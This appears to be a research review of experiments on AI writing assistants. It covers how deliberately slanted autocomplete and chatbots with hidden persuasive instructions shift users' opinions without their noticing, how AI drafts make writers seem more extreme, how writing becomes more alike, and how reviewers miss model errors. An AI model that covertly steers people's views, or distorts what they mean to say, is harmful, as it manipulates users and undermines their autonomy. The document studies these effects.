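A separate group of 500 people judged the opinions in the posts. Each judge read 25 sentences and marked whether each one argued that social media is good for society, bad for society, both or neither. When more than one judge labeled a sentence, their labels agreed 84% of the time. The judges also labeled a sample of the model's suggestions. In that sample, 86% of the complete sentences the model suggested supported the intended side, as did 62% of the sentences that the writer began and the model finished.

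### What people wrote

Unaided writers were mildly critical of social media, arguing that it is bad for society in 38% of their sentences and good in 28%. The odds that a sentence argued for social media were 2.04 times as high with the favorable assistant as without one, and the odds that a sentence argued against it were 2.0 times as high with the critical assistant.

Waldron (2023), in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, wrote that this made people twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with the assistant. But the judges labeled sentences, not paragraphs, and doubling the odds does not double the percentage. These odds ratios would raise the unaided group's share of favorable sentences from 28% to about 44%, and its share of critical ones from 38% to about 55%.

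The researchers also gave each post an average score from −1 (every sentence was critical) to 1 (every sentence was favorable). Each assistant moved the average by about 0.29 toward its own side (effect size d = 0.5).

People earned $1.50 for a task that took about six minutes, so they may have accepted suggestions simply to finish sooner. But Jakesch and colleagues point out that people with an assistant wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested text. Another 25% of sentences mixed their own words with the model's, and only 11.5% came entirely from the model. About one person in four accepted no suggestions, while one in ten took more than three-quarters of their post from the model.

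Convenience could explain more of the shift than is apparent from these figures. On the scale from −1 to 1, the judges' labels imply an average score of roughly 0.8 toward the intended side for a complete suggested sentence, and roughly 0.5 for one that the model finished. If the text people accepted had the same scores and replaced sentences like those of the unaided group, it would have moved the average post by 0.115 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.5, or about 0.22, which is three-quarters of the observed 0.29. The real share is probably lower, because people were more likely to accept suggestions they agreed with and might have written something similar anyway. Even so, much of the shift could have occurred without any change in the sentences people composed themselves.

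The researchers also compared people by how long they took. The assistant moved the average post by 0.38 among those who finished in under 160 seconds, and by 0.20 (d = 0.34) among those who took four to six minutes. So even people who had plenty of time to write five sentences leaned toward the assistant's side. The difference between fast and slow writers is harder to interpret because the researchers didn't assign people to write quickly or slowly. Accepting suggestions saves typing, so the fast group would include many people who accepted a lot of text even if haste didn't affect their judgment.

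### What people said they believed

After writing, participants answered the survey question "Overall, would you say social media is good for society?" Of those who had written unaided, 35% said yes and 33% said no. Of those who had used the favorable assistant, 45% said yes. The effect size was d = 0.22 for the favorable assistant and d = 0.19, in the other direction, for the critical one. Both effects on stated opinions were less than half the size of the effects on the posts.

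The researchers waited until the end to ask whether participants had believed, before taking part, that social media was good for society. They did not ask before the writing task because they worried that someone who had just declared a view would feel committed to it. The assistants also affected participants' recollections of their earlier views, by 14% of a standard deviation.

One explanation is that people whose views had shifted wrongly remembered having always held the new view. Another is that the groups differed slightly from the start, which would account for a good part of the apparent change in opinion. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations because it didn't measure opinions beforehand. But with about 500 people randomly assigned to each group, a chance difference of this size is unlikely, so the overall comparison between groups is still fairly sound.

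The problem is more serious for comparisons between people who agreed with their assistant and people who disagreed, because the researchers sorted them by this remembered opinion. Suppose someone disliked social media, accepted several favorable suggestions, changed their mind and then recalled having always liked it. The researchers would count them as having agreed with the assistant from the start. This would exaggerate how much more readily people accept suggestions they already agree with.

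The same caution applies to the results on awareness. The researchers asked people with an assistant whether its suggestions were reasonable and balanced. Only 10% of those who apparently shared its view said no, compared with 30% of those who apparently opposed it. More than half of the opponents agreed that the suggestions were balanced. About a third of those who apparently shared the assistant's view said it had inspired or changed their thinking, compared with about a fifth of the opponents.

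These answers show that many people did not notice the slant, but not how much it influenced them. Someone who says the assistant did not change their argument may be right, because the average effect was modest and many people's opinions probably did not change.

### Five more topics

*Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) reported two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people in total. The team included four of the five researchers from the original study. Science Advances published the work in March 2026 as *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*. Participants again wrote short essays, some of them with suggestions at the cursor, but these experiments added several comparisons to the earlier design. The table gives the designs as described in *AI autocomplete suggestions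 covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026).

| | Testing experiment | Four-topic experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,485 | 1,097 |
| Topic | Standardized testing in education | Death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking |
| Model | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| Slant | In favor of testing | Liberal or conservative, depending on the topic |
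| Comparison for attitudes | People who wrote unaided | Each person's own view weeks earlier, and people who wrote unaided |
| Added conditions | A list of the model's arguments, shown before writing | A warning before writing, or a debriefing after it |

The suggestions were about 24 words long, enough to state a position and a reason. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant began a death penalty essay with "In my view," and the assistant continued that the penalty should be illegal because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment.

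In the testing experiment, people with the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position, on a scale from 1 to 5, than people without it. If the standard deviation of the answers was between 1 and 1.5 points, as is common on such a scale, the effect would be roughly 0.3 to 0.5 standard deviations. That would be larger than the effects on opinion in the social media experiment, although the topic, the model and the length of the suggestions all differed.

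In the four-topic experiment, the attitudes of people who used the assistant also shifted toward its side compared with their answers weeks earlier, while those of the unaided group did not. This is better evidence that opinions changed, because the researchers did not have to rely on people's memory of their earlier views, and after several weeks people were unlikely to feel bound by their earlier answers. The result also extends beyond social media to issues such as the death penalty, on which many people have firm opinions. However, both models are now outdated, and this is not an independent replication because the team overlaps heavily with the original one.

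Participants were again largely unaware of the influence. According to Science News, about three-quarters called the suggestions reasonable and balanced, and most denied that the assistant had affected their thinking or arguments.

### People who accepted nothing

In the testing experiment, about 30% of the people with the assistant accepted none of its words. According to Dolan, they too shifted toward its position. People's opinions can therefore change even when they don't use the model's sentences in their essays.

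This comparison has a weakness, because people chose whether to accept suggestions. Those who accepted none may have differed from the unaided group before they started writing. In the social media experiment, people seemed less likely to accept suggestions they disagreed with. If the same was true here, those who accepted none would have started further from the assistant's position than the average participant. That would make a shift toward it harder to find, and the result more convincing. But people may also have ignored the suggestions for reasons unrelated to the topic, such as typing quickly or disliking autocomplete.

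The finding does not rule out self-perception, because a writer can read a suggestion without accepting it and make the same argument in different words. The essay then leans toward the assistant's side without containing any of its text, and the writer may still infer their own opinion from what they wrote. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) describe writers elaborating on suggested ideas in this way. To test whether opinions shift even when people don't write about the topic, an experimenter could show them the suggestions while they write about something unrelated.

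### Reading an argument or writing with it

Williams-Ceci and colleagues tested whether the assistant influences people only by supplying persuasive information. They had some participants in the testing experiment read a list of the model's arguments and then write their essays unaided. The assistant had a stronger effect than the list. The researchers conclude that the information in the suggestions doesn't fully explain their influence, and attribute part of it to people working the assistant's views into their own writing.

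The comparison weakens a purely informational explanation, but it doesn't isolate the effect of writing, because people who read the list also wrote an essay afterward and could have used the list's arguments. A list is also easier to skim than a suggestion that appears at the cursor, where the writer is already looking. Suggestions recur throughout the task, and because they continue the writer's own sentence, they may be more relevant than a fixed list. Someone might learn more from the assistant simply because they paid more attention to it.

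Other experiments show that people's attitudes can shift without any writing. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) reports an experiment in which 2,004 people viewed mock pages of search results on four debated topics. People who saw an AI summary ended up closer to its stance than people who saw none. Summaries at the top of the page shifted attitudes more than those in the middle, which suggests that prominence matters.

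Talking with a slanted model can have a similar effect. In *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), Republicans and Democrats discussed lesser-known political topics with a liberal, conservative or neutral model. People moved toward the model's slant even when it conflicted with their own politics. Unlike the social media experiment, this one included a neutral model, so it could separate the effect of each slant from the effect of using AI.

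Arguing for an opposing view can also change people's attitudes, even without suggestions from a model. In *The Ideological Turing Test for moderation of issue-based affective animosity* (2025), people wrote from either their own perspective or the opposing one. Their stance moved by 0.91 points on the response scale (interval 0.56 to 1.26) after they wrote from the opposing perspective, but by only 0.12 points, with an interval that includes zero, after they wrote from their own.

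Self-perception and cognitive dissonance theory explain this differently, but both predict that people will change their attitudes more when they freely chose to write something. Under self-perception, this is because people learn little about their own views from an essay they had to write. Dissonance theory holds that people feel uncomfortable when their behavior conflicts with their beliefs and may adjust the beliefs to relieve the discomfort, but someone who was ordered to write the essay can blame the order instead.

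*A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* tested this prediction with 4,898 participants in 39 laboratories. Most labs had students argue for raising tuition fees, which students tend to oppose. The experimenters reminded some students that writing the essay was voluntary and told others to write it. The two groups' attitudes afterward were almost identical (d = −0.03). However, students who argued for the policy ended up with different attitudes from students who wrote about something neutral.

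Both theories have trouble explaining the result. It fits better with biased scanning, the idea that people who have spent time producing arguments for one side recall those arguments more easily when asked for their opinion. Writing would then persuade people much as other people's arguments do, except that writers supply some of the arguments themselves. A slanted assistant could start this process by suggesting a reason that the writer then develops.

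Still, the students knew they were arguing for an assigned position. Someone who writes a post with an assistant is supposed to give their own opinion and may not notice the slant, so they have a better reason to treat the post as evidence of what they think. The replication therefore weakens the case for self-perception but does not settle whether it occurs with writing assistants.

In the social media experiment, Jakesch and colleagues found that people's posts leaned toward the assistant's side from the first sentence instead of shifting gradually. They therefore doubt that persuasion by argument fully explains the effect. But the assistant could show a complete argument at the writer's first pause, before the first sentence was finished, and someone persuaded by it would lean its way immediately. The experiment also did not measure what people believed at each point, so the pattern describes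 only what they wrote.

The researchers also interpret the strong influence on people who accepted many suggestions as support for a behavioral explanation such as self-perception. But these people may have accepted many suggestions because they already agreed with them.

### Social pressure and warnings

People sometimes adopt a view to meet someone else's expectations, and they may treat a computer program as if it were a person. Jakesch and colleagues considered this possibility because participants thought highly of the assistant. Of those who apparently shared its view, 84% called it knowledgeable and expert, and only 15% of those who apparently disagreed with it said it was not.

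However, the experiment presented the assistant as a tool with no personality, and in their comments participants did not seem to feel obliged to go along with it. They also answered the later survey without the assistant, so any pressure would have had to last beyond the interaction. Believing that a source is knowledgeable is different from wanting its approval, and a person may reasonably give more weight to an argument from a source that seems well informed.

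In the four-topic experiment, the researchers told some participants before the task that the assistant was biased, and told others right after they finished writing. Neither message reduced the shift in attitudes. Study coauthor Mor Naaman summed up the result as "nothing helped" in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*.

The result fits better with persuasion by argument than with deference to an assistant people regarded as an impartial expert, since learning that the assistant was biased should have weakened that deference. A reason can be good even when it comes from a biased source, so someone who finds it convincing need not discard it after a warning. But a careful reader would also ask which reasons a biased source had left out, and participants apparently made little allowance for that.

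The warnings' failure is also consistent with self-perception. A person who knows the assistant is biased may still see the finished essay as their own work, especially if they typed most of it.

The experiment may have been too small to detect a modest benefit from the warnings. If the 1,097 participants were divided evenly among four groups (unaided, unwarned, warned and debriefed), each would have had about 274 people. With groups of that size, researchers could easily miss the effect of a warning that reduced the shift by a quarter. Lead author Sterling Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the messages had not made "any dent" in the shift and also that they had not "reliably" reduced it, which is the safer description.

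### Could participants have been trying to please the researchers?

Participants who guess what an experiment is about may give the answers they think the researchers want. Psychologists call this a demand effect. Here, it would mean that people reported the assistant's opinion without adopting it.

Jakesch and colleagues asked participants what they thought the study was about. About 14% mentioned that it might concern the assistant's effect on people's opinions. Most thought it was about attitudes to social media or the use of writing assistants. The researchers avoided asking the main opinion question right after the writing task, and in the later experiments they mixed questions about unrelated topics into the final survey.

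More general evidence also suggests that demand effects are less of a threat than they seem. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) describes a test by Mummolo and Peterson (2019) with more than 12,000 participants, in which telling people the hypothesis did not alter the treatment effects. The warnings about the biased assistant are further evidence, because they gave participants more reason to suspect what the researchers were studying but did not noticeably change the result.

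None of this rules out the simpler possibility that participants wanted to appear consistent. Someone who has just written that standardized tests are fair may not want to say the opposite a few minutes later, even if they have no idea what the researchers expect. Their survey answer would then match their essay without reflecting a change of mind. Measuring attitudes again after a few weeks, in a survey that seemed unrelated to the essay, would help separate this from a change in belief, because people who no longer remember their essays have little reason to stay consistent with them.

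### Milder slants and later measurements

The researchers deliberately made their assistants strongly one-sided to test whether such influence was possible. Jakesch and colleagues expect most deployed assistants to generate less definite opinions. They also note that a single session may understate the influence of a mild slant, since people use the same assistant repeatedly and millions of others may use it too.

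A field experiment suggests that a weak slant can have little effect even when it is repeated over several weeks. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot platform running on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to different versions. For eight weeks, one version argued against each user's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. It shifted attitudes by only 0.034 standard deviations. In another group, a single openly persuasive conversation at the end of the study shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations.

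One reason was that basic income seldom came up. The slanted chatbot mentioned it in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never saw a mention. But rarity does not fully explain the result. People whose earlier conversations suggested they would give the chatbot the most openings to mention basic income had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those expected to give the fewest, yet they were no more persuaded. The mentions were also brief, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the openly persuasive conversation.

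Once someone starts an essay on a topic, a writing assistant can suggest an argument at every pause, and the writer has to accept, ignore or write around it. Participants in the experiments with slanted assistants therefore saw about as much persuasive material as people in openly persuasive conversations, although they did not recognize it as persuasion. A deployed assistant with a milder slant would probably have less effect per essay, and people use autocomplete for many messages that don't involve public issues.

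It's also unclear how long the influence of a writing assistant lasts. The social media experiment took about six minutes on average, and participants reported their opinions during the same session. Jakesch and colleagues thought the shift was probably temporary. The later experiments measured participants' initial attitudes weeks beforehand, but they too tested only short-term effects.

Velez and colleagues collected longer-term data in an experiment before the basic income one. They paid 4,423 people to discuss social media with a chatbot, randomly assigning them to a version that argued that social media benefits mental health or one that gave a balanced account. While the slanted version was running, its users' attitudes were 0.17 standard deviations more favorable on a five-question index than those of the balanced version's users. The gap was 0.10 three weeks later and between 0.06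 and 0.08 over the fifth to eighth weeks. After about nine weeks, it was 0.03 and no longer statistically significant.

The slanted chatbot had its largest effects on whether people thought that scientists agree social media is harmful and that too much of it harms young people, shifting each belief by nearly 0.2 standard deviations. It shifted beliefs about whether social media does more good than harm for mental health overall by only 0.07. The hidden instructions had told the model to cite research finding small, neutral or positive effects, so users seem to have absorbed claims about the evidence more than a general verdict, as one would expect if the arguments persuaded them. However, the researchers had not preregistered this test, and its participants were talking with a chatbot. People who have written an argument into their own post may remember it for longer.

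## Do suggestions narrow what writers say and consider?

Suggestions could steer writers' attention and so change what they write about, even if their opinions stayed the same. A survey on whether social media is good for society would miss this, so researchers have to look at which ideas appear in the text and whether each first came from the writer or the model.

### Judging sentences instead of finding ideas

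Bhat and colleagues had 19 people write about social media with the same kind of slanted GPT-3 assistant that Jakesch and colleagues had used. Right afterward, an interviewer replayed each session, showing the text and suggestions as they had appeared, and paused to ask what the writer had been thinking. The replay gave people something definite to comment on, but one of the questions, "What did this suggestion make you think?", presupposed that the suggestion had made them think something.

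People usually began with their own ideas, such as friends they had made during the pandemic. When they paused for a second or two to plan a sentence, a suggestion appeared and they read it. One person said, "Now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence," and tried to type fast enough to keep the suggestions from appearing.

Judging a sentence took less effort than composing one. People considered whether they agreed with a suggestion, and some accepted it as long as it didn't contradict their views. One writer had planned to focus on the benefits of social media but accepted suggestions about fake news, mental health and harassment because they "weren't wrong". Another said they would not have thought of misinformation and hate speech without the assistant. People then reworded the accepted sentences or added examples from their own lives, usually keeping the main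 idea. They felt in control because they could reject or edit anything, but they couldn't choose which ideas the assistant offered.

Bhat and colleagues also reanalyzed logs of 1,291 sessions from the original experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, including 462 in which people wrote unaided. People with an assistant took about 31% of their text from it but finished only 7.5% sooner, in about 249 seconds instead of 269. Suggestions were on their screens for about 110 seconds. The unaided writers' pauses would have triggered suggestions for only 72 seconds. The assisted writers therefore seem to have spent about 58 fewer seconds typing but 38 more seconds pausing, presumably to read the suggestions.

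### Topics in the suggestions and in the essays

Bhat and colleagues examined whether suggested ideas ended up in the essays. They used newer OpenAI models to help sort the text into 20 topics, such as loneliness or keeping in touch with family, and then compared each topic's share of the suggestions with its share of the essays. "Addiction and distraction", for example, made up 18.6% of the critical assistant's suggestions and 14.5% of the text in essays written with it. They repeated each analysis after removing the text that people had accepted from the assistant.

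| | Whole essay | Only the writer's own words |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in a topic's share of the text for each 1-point difference in its share of the suggestions | 0.64 points | 0.24 points |
| Share of the variation this accounts for | 85% | 51% |
| Additional words on a topic for each suggestion about it | 4.43 | 1.95 |
| Odds of writing about a topic after at least one suggestion about it, compared with none | 3.97 times | 1.65 times |

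Removing the suggested text that writers accepted weakens the association by more than half. The remaining association is consistent with the interviews, in which people described developing suggested ideas in their own words.

Bhat and colleagues say their work "is not strictly causal". Jakesch and colleagues did assign the assistants at random, so the assistants must have caused the overall differences in topics between the groups' essays. But they didn't randomize the topics of individual suggestions. The model continued whatever the writer had typed, so someone who started a sentence about cyberbullying would probably get a suggestion about cyberbullying because of their own choice of topic. Essay length could also inflate the word counts, because someone who writes a long essay pauses more, sees more suggestions and writes more words on most topics, even if the suggestions have no influence.

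The 85% and 51% describe only 40 data points, the averages for 20 topics with each of two assistants. They don't show how closely any one person followed the suggestions. A better test would give everyone an assistant with the same opinion and randomly vary which reasons it suggested. These assistants were also one-sided, and an ordinary one would probably narrow the range of topics people write about less.

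### Approving a whole draft

People who accept a suggested sentence while writing may not have worked out what they wanted to say. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, studied people who had already done so. They gave 1,501 British adults three political propositions each. For each proposition, participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. One of three models (Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or ChatGPT-4o, all since superseded) then wrote another paragraph based on the participant's rating, reasons or paragraph.

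The researchers asked people to edit the model's paragraph until it reflected their opinion. People changed it only 23% of the time, usually slightly. In 63% of cases they preferred it to the one they had written themselves, and in about half of those cases they said it expressed their opinion better. Their own paragraph was already finished, so choosing the model's saved them no work.

About 10,000 other people then rated the paragraphs without knowing who or what had written them. On a 100-point scale, the same writers seemed 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident with a model's help, and their paragraphs seemed 9.5 points clearer and 23.4 points more informative. These figures include the writers' edits and leave out the 16% of cases in which writers preferred their own version, since those writers would be unlikely to send the model's.

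Röttger and colleagues also asked the writers to describe themselves on the same scales, and found that readers' impressions were less accurate when a model had helped with the writing. This suggests that the models weren't simply expressing convictions that people had struggled to put into words. The distortion was greatest, averaging about 10 points across 20 scales, when the model had only a rating or a list of reasons to work from. It was still 4.8 points when the model had the person's full paragraph and was told to rewrite it.

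### Not noticing, or not minding?

Most writers disliked the idea of seeming more extreme. On average, they rated the acceptability of AI making them seem so at 35 out of 100, compared with 81 for making their writing clearer. They may have approved the paragraphs because they didn't notice the exaggeration, or because they noticed it but tolerated it to get better prose.

Röttger and colleagues tried to distinguish these explanations in a second experiment with 669 writers. Some read a warning that AI tends to make people's political opinions seem more extreme and less open to change. Others read that it tends to make writing clearer and more relevant, and a third group read both messages. They all had to acknowledge the message before they could edit the model's paragraph, and again before choosing between the two versions. None of the messages had a significant effect. Writers who saw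 no message edited the model's paragraph 23.1% of the time and preferred it 57.8% of the time.

The researchers conclude that people's preference for the AI text probably isn't due to ignorance that AI can distort their views. But a writer could believe the warning, reread the draft and still think it matched their opinion. The 4.5-point difference is an average over thousands of ratings, and one person might have no way to detect it in a single paragraph. The experiment could also easily have missed a five-point drop in preference for the AI version, because only about 170 people were in the group that saw no message and 154 in the group warned about extremity.

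In a third experiment, with 769 writers, Röttger and colleagues changed the drafts instead. Telling the model to preserve the writer's position had little effect. They had more success generating several drafts and automatically picking the one predicted to sound about as extreme as the writer's own paragraph, which reduced the added extremity from 7.4 points to 3.4. But people then preferred the AI version only 48.8% of the time, down from 58.9%, and the selected drafts lost about a quarter of their advantage in clarity and confidence.

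This suggests that the prose people like tends to come with exaggeration, which they say they dislike. People who chose the clearer, more confident draft may have knowingly accepted the exaggeration, or they may not have noticed it. Researchers could tell which by showing writers how readers had rated both of their paragraphs. Writers who then toned down the AI version probably hadn't noticed the exaggeration, while those who left it alone were willing to accept it.

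### Do different people's writing become more alike?

If many people use the same model, their writing may become more alike, even if each is satisfied with the result. To measure this, researchers often convert each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. They calculate the cosine similarity of two embeddings, which is higher when the texts are more alike, up to a maximum of 1.

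Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, used this measure on stories by 293 people. They randomly assigned people to write an eight-sentence story unaided, with the option of one story idea from GPT-4, or with the option of up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories. Stories by writers offered up to five ideas scored 8.1% higher than unaided stories for novelty and 9.0% higher for usefulness, meaning suitability for the audience and for publication as a book.

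The assisted stories were also more alike. On a scale from 0 to 100, each story's similarity to the average of the others in its group was 0.87 points higher when writers could get one idea and 0.72 points higher when they could get up to five. Both increases are small, about a tenth of the gap between the most and least typical unaided stories.

Padmakumar and He (2023), in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, found that essays written with InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained on human feedback, had more similar key points than essays written alone, while GPT-3 itself had no significant effect. They hired 38 experienced writers to produce 300 essays on topics such as what students should learn at school. In each session, a writer completed one essay alone, one with GPT-3 and one with InstructGPT. The researchers had another model summarize each essay as a list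 of key points, then measured how much the wording of these lists overlapped on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.154 for essays written alone, 0.158 for those written with GPT-3 and 0.166 for those written with InstructGPT, which is 8% higher than for writing alone.

Writers took about a third of their text from the model whether they used InstructGPT or GPT-3, so the amount of help can't explain why only InstructGPT had a clear effect. But InstructGPT's suggestions were less varied. Each request brought up five possible continuations, and InstructGPT's overlapped with one another almost twice as much as GPT-3's. Both models are long out of date, but developers still train models on human feedback, as they did with InstructGPT.

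Convergence can also be lopsided when a model's writing resembles one group's more than another's. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write about a favorite food, public figure and festival, and to write an email requesting leave. Some had inline suggestions from GPT-4o. The average similarity between an Indian's text and an American's text on the same subject was 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 with them (d = 0.44). Texts by people from the same country were also more alike with suggestions, but the difference was smaller (d = 0.26 for Indians and 0.33 for Americans).

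Suggestions moved Indians' writing toward unaided American writing (d = 0.22) more than they moved Americans' writing toward unaided Indian writing (d = 0.12). They also made writers' countries harder to identify. A simple classifier's accuracy fell from 90.6% to 83.5% overall, and from 82.9% to 60% for the emails, which had no national dishes or festivals to reveal the writer's country. Agarwal and colleagues' statistical tests overstate the certainty of these results because they treat thousands of pairs of texts, written by only 118 people, as independent.

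### How better texts can make a less varied set

Suggestions can narrow writing by improving weak texts more than strong ones. In Doshi and Hauser's experiment, the option of five ideas raised novelty by 10.7% among people who did worst on a separate creativity test, but had little effect among those who did best. In Röttger and colleagues' study of political paragraphs, the model's version raised apparent confidence by about 18 points for people who had seemed unconfident in their own words, and by fewer than three for those who had already seemed confident. The writers therefore became harder to tell apart, even though nobody had borrowed another person's ideas.

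Suggestions can also narrow what people write by giving many of them the same good idea. Suppose 100 people would each have thought of a different plot, most of them dull, and the model offers everyone the same exciting one. Every story might improve, but readers would get one plot instead of 100. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, in which each person benefits from a choice that leaves the group worse off.

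Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, give a formula for how variety changes as more people use the same model. They define variety as the average dissimilarity between two texts picked at random. If a fraction x of people use the model, the variety is

(1 − x)² × A + x² × B + 2x(1 − x) × C

where A is the average dissimilarity between two unaided texts, B between two assisted texts, and C between an unaided text and an assisted one. Suppose that A and C are both 0.6 and B is 0.4. Variety falls only from 0.6 to 0.592 as the first fifth of people adopt the model. As the last fifth adopt it, variety falls from 0.472 to 0.4, which is nine times as much. The average quality, meanwhile, rises by the same amount each time. Early users therefore get the benefits of the model without noticeably reducing variety,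 and the loss becomes obvious only once most people use it.

Nguyen and colleagues collected short stories and imaginative scientific hypotheses written with Qwen3-235B, a more recent model than those in the earlier experiments. Quality rose and variety fell as the share of assisted texts increased. The texts varied most when people wrote alone and least when the model did. Variety fell in between when people edited the model's draft or the model polished theirs.

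Model suggestions don't have to reduce variety. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) extended Doshi and Hauser's experiment using plots that a model had written in ten different personas. It suggests that stories become alike because everyone gets the same version of the model. In *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2025), networks of people, models or both produced stories over many rounds. The mixed networks began with about as much variety as the human ones but ended with the most. Under the formula, mixing could help if C is larger than A, meaning that assisted texts differ more from unaided ones than unaided ones do from each other. Variety then rises when a few people start using the model.

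### When suggestions widen the search

Suggestions may help people who don't know where to begin. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) asked 71 students to look for failures in a shopping chatbot. Most had never done this kind of testing. Each student spent 12 minutes working alone and 12 minutes with tools running on Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of which suggested messages to send to the chatbot. About half worked alone first.

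With the tools, students tried an average of 3.3 different approaches instead of 2.5, and 14.2% of their messages exposed a failure, compared with 4.0% without them. Twenty-four students said the suggestions led them to consider ideas they might not have thought of. But students also sent more messages with the tools, about 4.4 each instead of 3.5. The number of approaches per message hardly changed (0.76 instead of 0.72), so much of the increase in approaches could be due to working faster.

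The class as a whole didn't try more types of approach either. Without the tools, students had already tried every type on the researchers' list at least once. With the tools, more students tried each type, and the median rose from 10 students to about 21. Each student explored more widely, but their choices overlapped more, much like the writers whose stories improved but became more alike.

Suggestions were less helpful to students who already had a plan. One student said that suggestions provided a starting point when they had no specific idea, but did little to deepen an idea that was already clear. Six students felt restricted by the suggestions, and one of them noticed that they had begun writing their own messages in a similar style after using a few. Park and colleagues call this anchoring, but it could equally be attention steering. The evidence for narrowing comes from these few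 comments. The researchers didn't record who had an idea beforehand, so they couldn't test whether suggestions narrowed those students' searches more than others'.

### How much do attention steering and early stopping explain?

Two of the people Bhat and colleagues interviewed said they disagreed with what the assistant had suggested and argued against it, so they ended up writing about a point from the suggestion. This is what attention steering predicts, and neither persuasion nor a liking for the model's prose would explain it. But two people's recollections can't show how common this is, and the link between suggested topics and people's own words could partly arise because the model bases its suggestions on what the writer has already written.

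Padmakumar and He found evidence that InstructGPT's suggestions did not narrow writers' own thinking. The extra similarity in essays written with InstructGPT came from the model's text. The key points that writers wrote themselves were no more alike with InstructGPT than with GPT-3, and their choice of phrases was about the same as when they wrote alone. If InstructGPT's repetitive suggestions had steered people's thinking, their own points should have become more alike too.

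The two studies may be compatible. Padmakumar and He's writers asked for suggestions when they wanted them and saw five at a time, so they could finish a thought first and had alternatives to compare. Bhat and colleagues' writers got a single suggestion whenever they paused, and it always supported the same side. Padmakumar and He also compared people's own key points between the two models, not with essays written alone, so they would have missed any influence that both models had equally.

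In interviews, some people said they accepted a sentence because it was good enough, which fits the idea that writers stop searching early. Bhat and colleagues similarly suggest that accepting a passable suggestion was easier than looking for something better. Early stopping is a weaker explanation for the similar stories. People who could request up to five ideas from GPT-4 asked for 2.55 on average, so many looked beyond the first, yet their stories converged nearly as much as those of people who could get only one. The ideas were probably too alike for further searching to help. These writers also earned nothing extra for originality, so they had little reason to search harder.

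The Indian writers' texts suggest that both mechanisms are weaker when people already know what they want to say. GPT-4o's first suggestion for a favorite food was always pizza or sushi, and for a festival it was always Christmas. Only 14% of Indian writers with suggestions chose Christmas, compared with 12.5% of those without. Nobody in the Indian group wrote about the first public figure it suggested.

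Writers left out more of the detail when they had suggestions. Unaided Indian writers described worshipping the goddess Lakshmi at Diwali, or the nutmeg and date chutney that go with a regional biryani. With suggestions, they more often wrote about family gatherings and "rich flavors". A writer who has settled on Diwali may accept a bland but accurate sentence about it and never recall the rituals, as early stopping predicts. But Agarwal and colleagues illustrate this with selected examples and do not report how often it happened.

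Fluency is a more natural explanation than either mechanism for why people preferred the models' political paragraphs. Those writers gave up their own phrasing, but they had already put their reasons into words, so the draft couldn't have cut short their search for ideas.

The students testing the chatbot seem more likely to have stopped early when writing their reports than when searching for failures. One tool drafted a report on each conversation, and students submitted 150 of the 160 drafts unchanged. One student said they felt more connected to the reports they wrote alone and hadn't spent much time thinking about the others.

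## Why do reviewers miss errors in model output?

A student who submits a model's report unchanged may have checked every line or barely glanced at it. Writers who approve an exaggerated version of their own opinion are just as hard to interpret, because there is no correct answer for how confident their paragraph should sound. Researchers can learn more from tasks with known answers, such as checking a fact or diagnosing a patient, because they can compare what people do when the model is right with what they do when it is wrong.

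A reviewer may miss an error because of automation bias, fluency or justified reliance, or because they lack the skill to catch it even without seeing the model's answer. Telling these causes apart usually requires measuring how well people do without the model, and only some experiments did this.

### Fact-checking with a model's explanation

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 people, in five groups of 16, to judge whether claims were true or false. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia articles, aiming to make them as deceptive as possible. Each participant judged 20 claims, half of them true. One group saw only the claims, and another also saw ten passages from Wikipedia. A third group saw a verdict and explanation from GPT-3.5, a model now long out of date, which had received the same passages. Its verdict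 was right for 78% of the claims.

The table shows how often each group judged claims correctly, with separate figures for claims the model got right and claims it got wrong. It divides the claims this way for every group, including those who never saw the model's verdict.

| Help | Claims the model got right | Claims the model got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
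| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| One explanation for each side | 73% | 56% |

Across all the claims, people with the explanation scored 74%, compared with 73% for people with the passages and 59% for people with no help. They took about a minute per claim, while people with the passages took two and a half minutes. But when the explanation was wrong, people who saw it did worse than people with no help.

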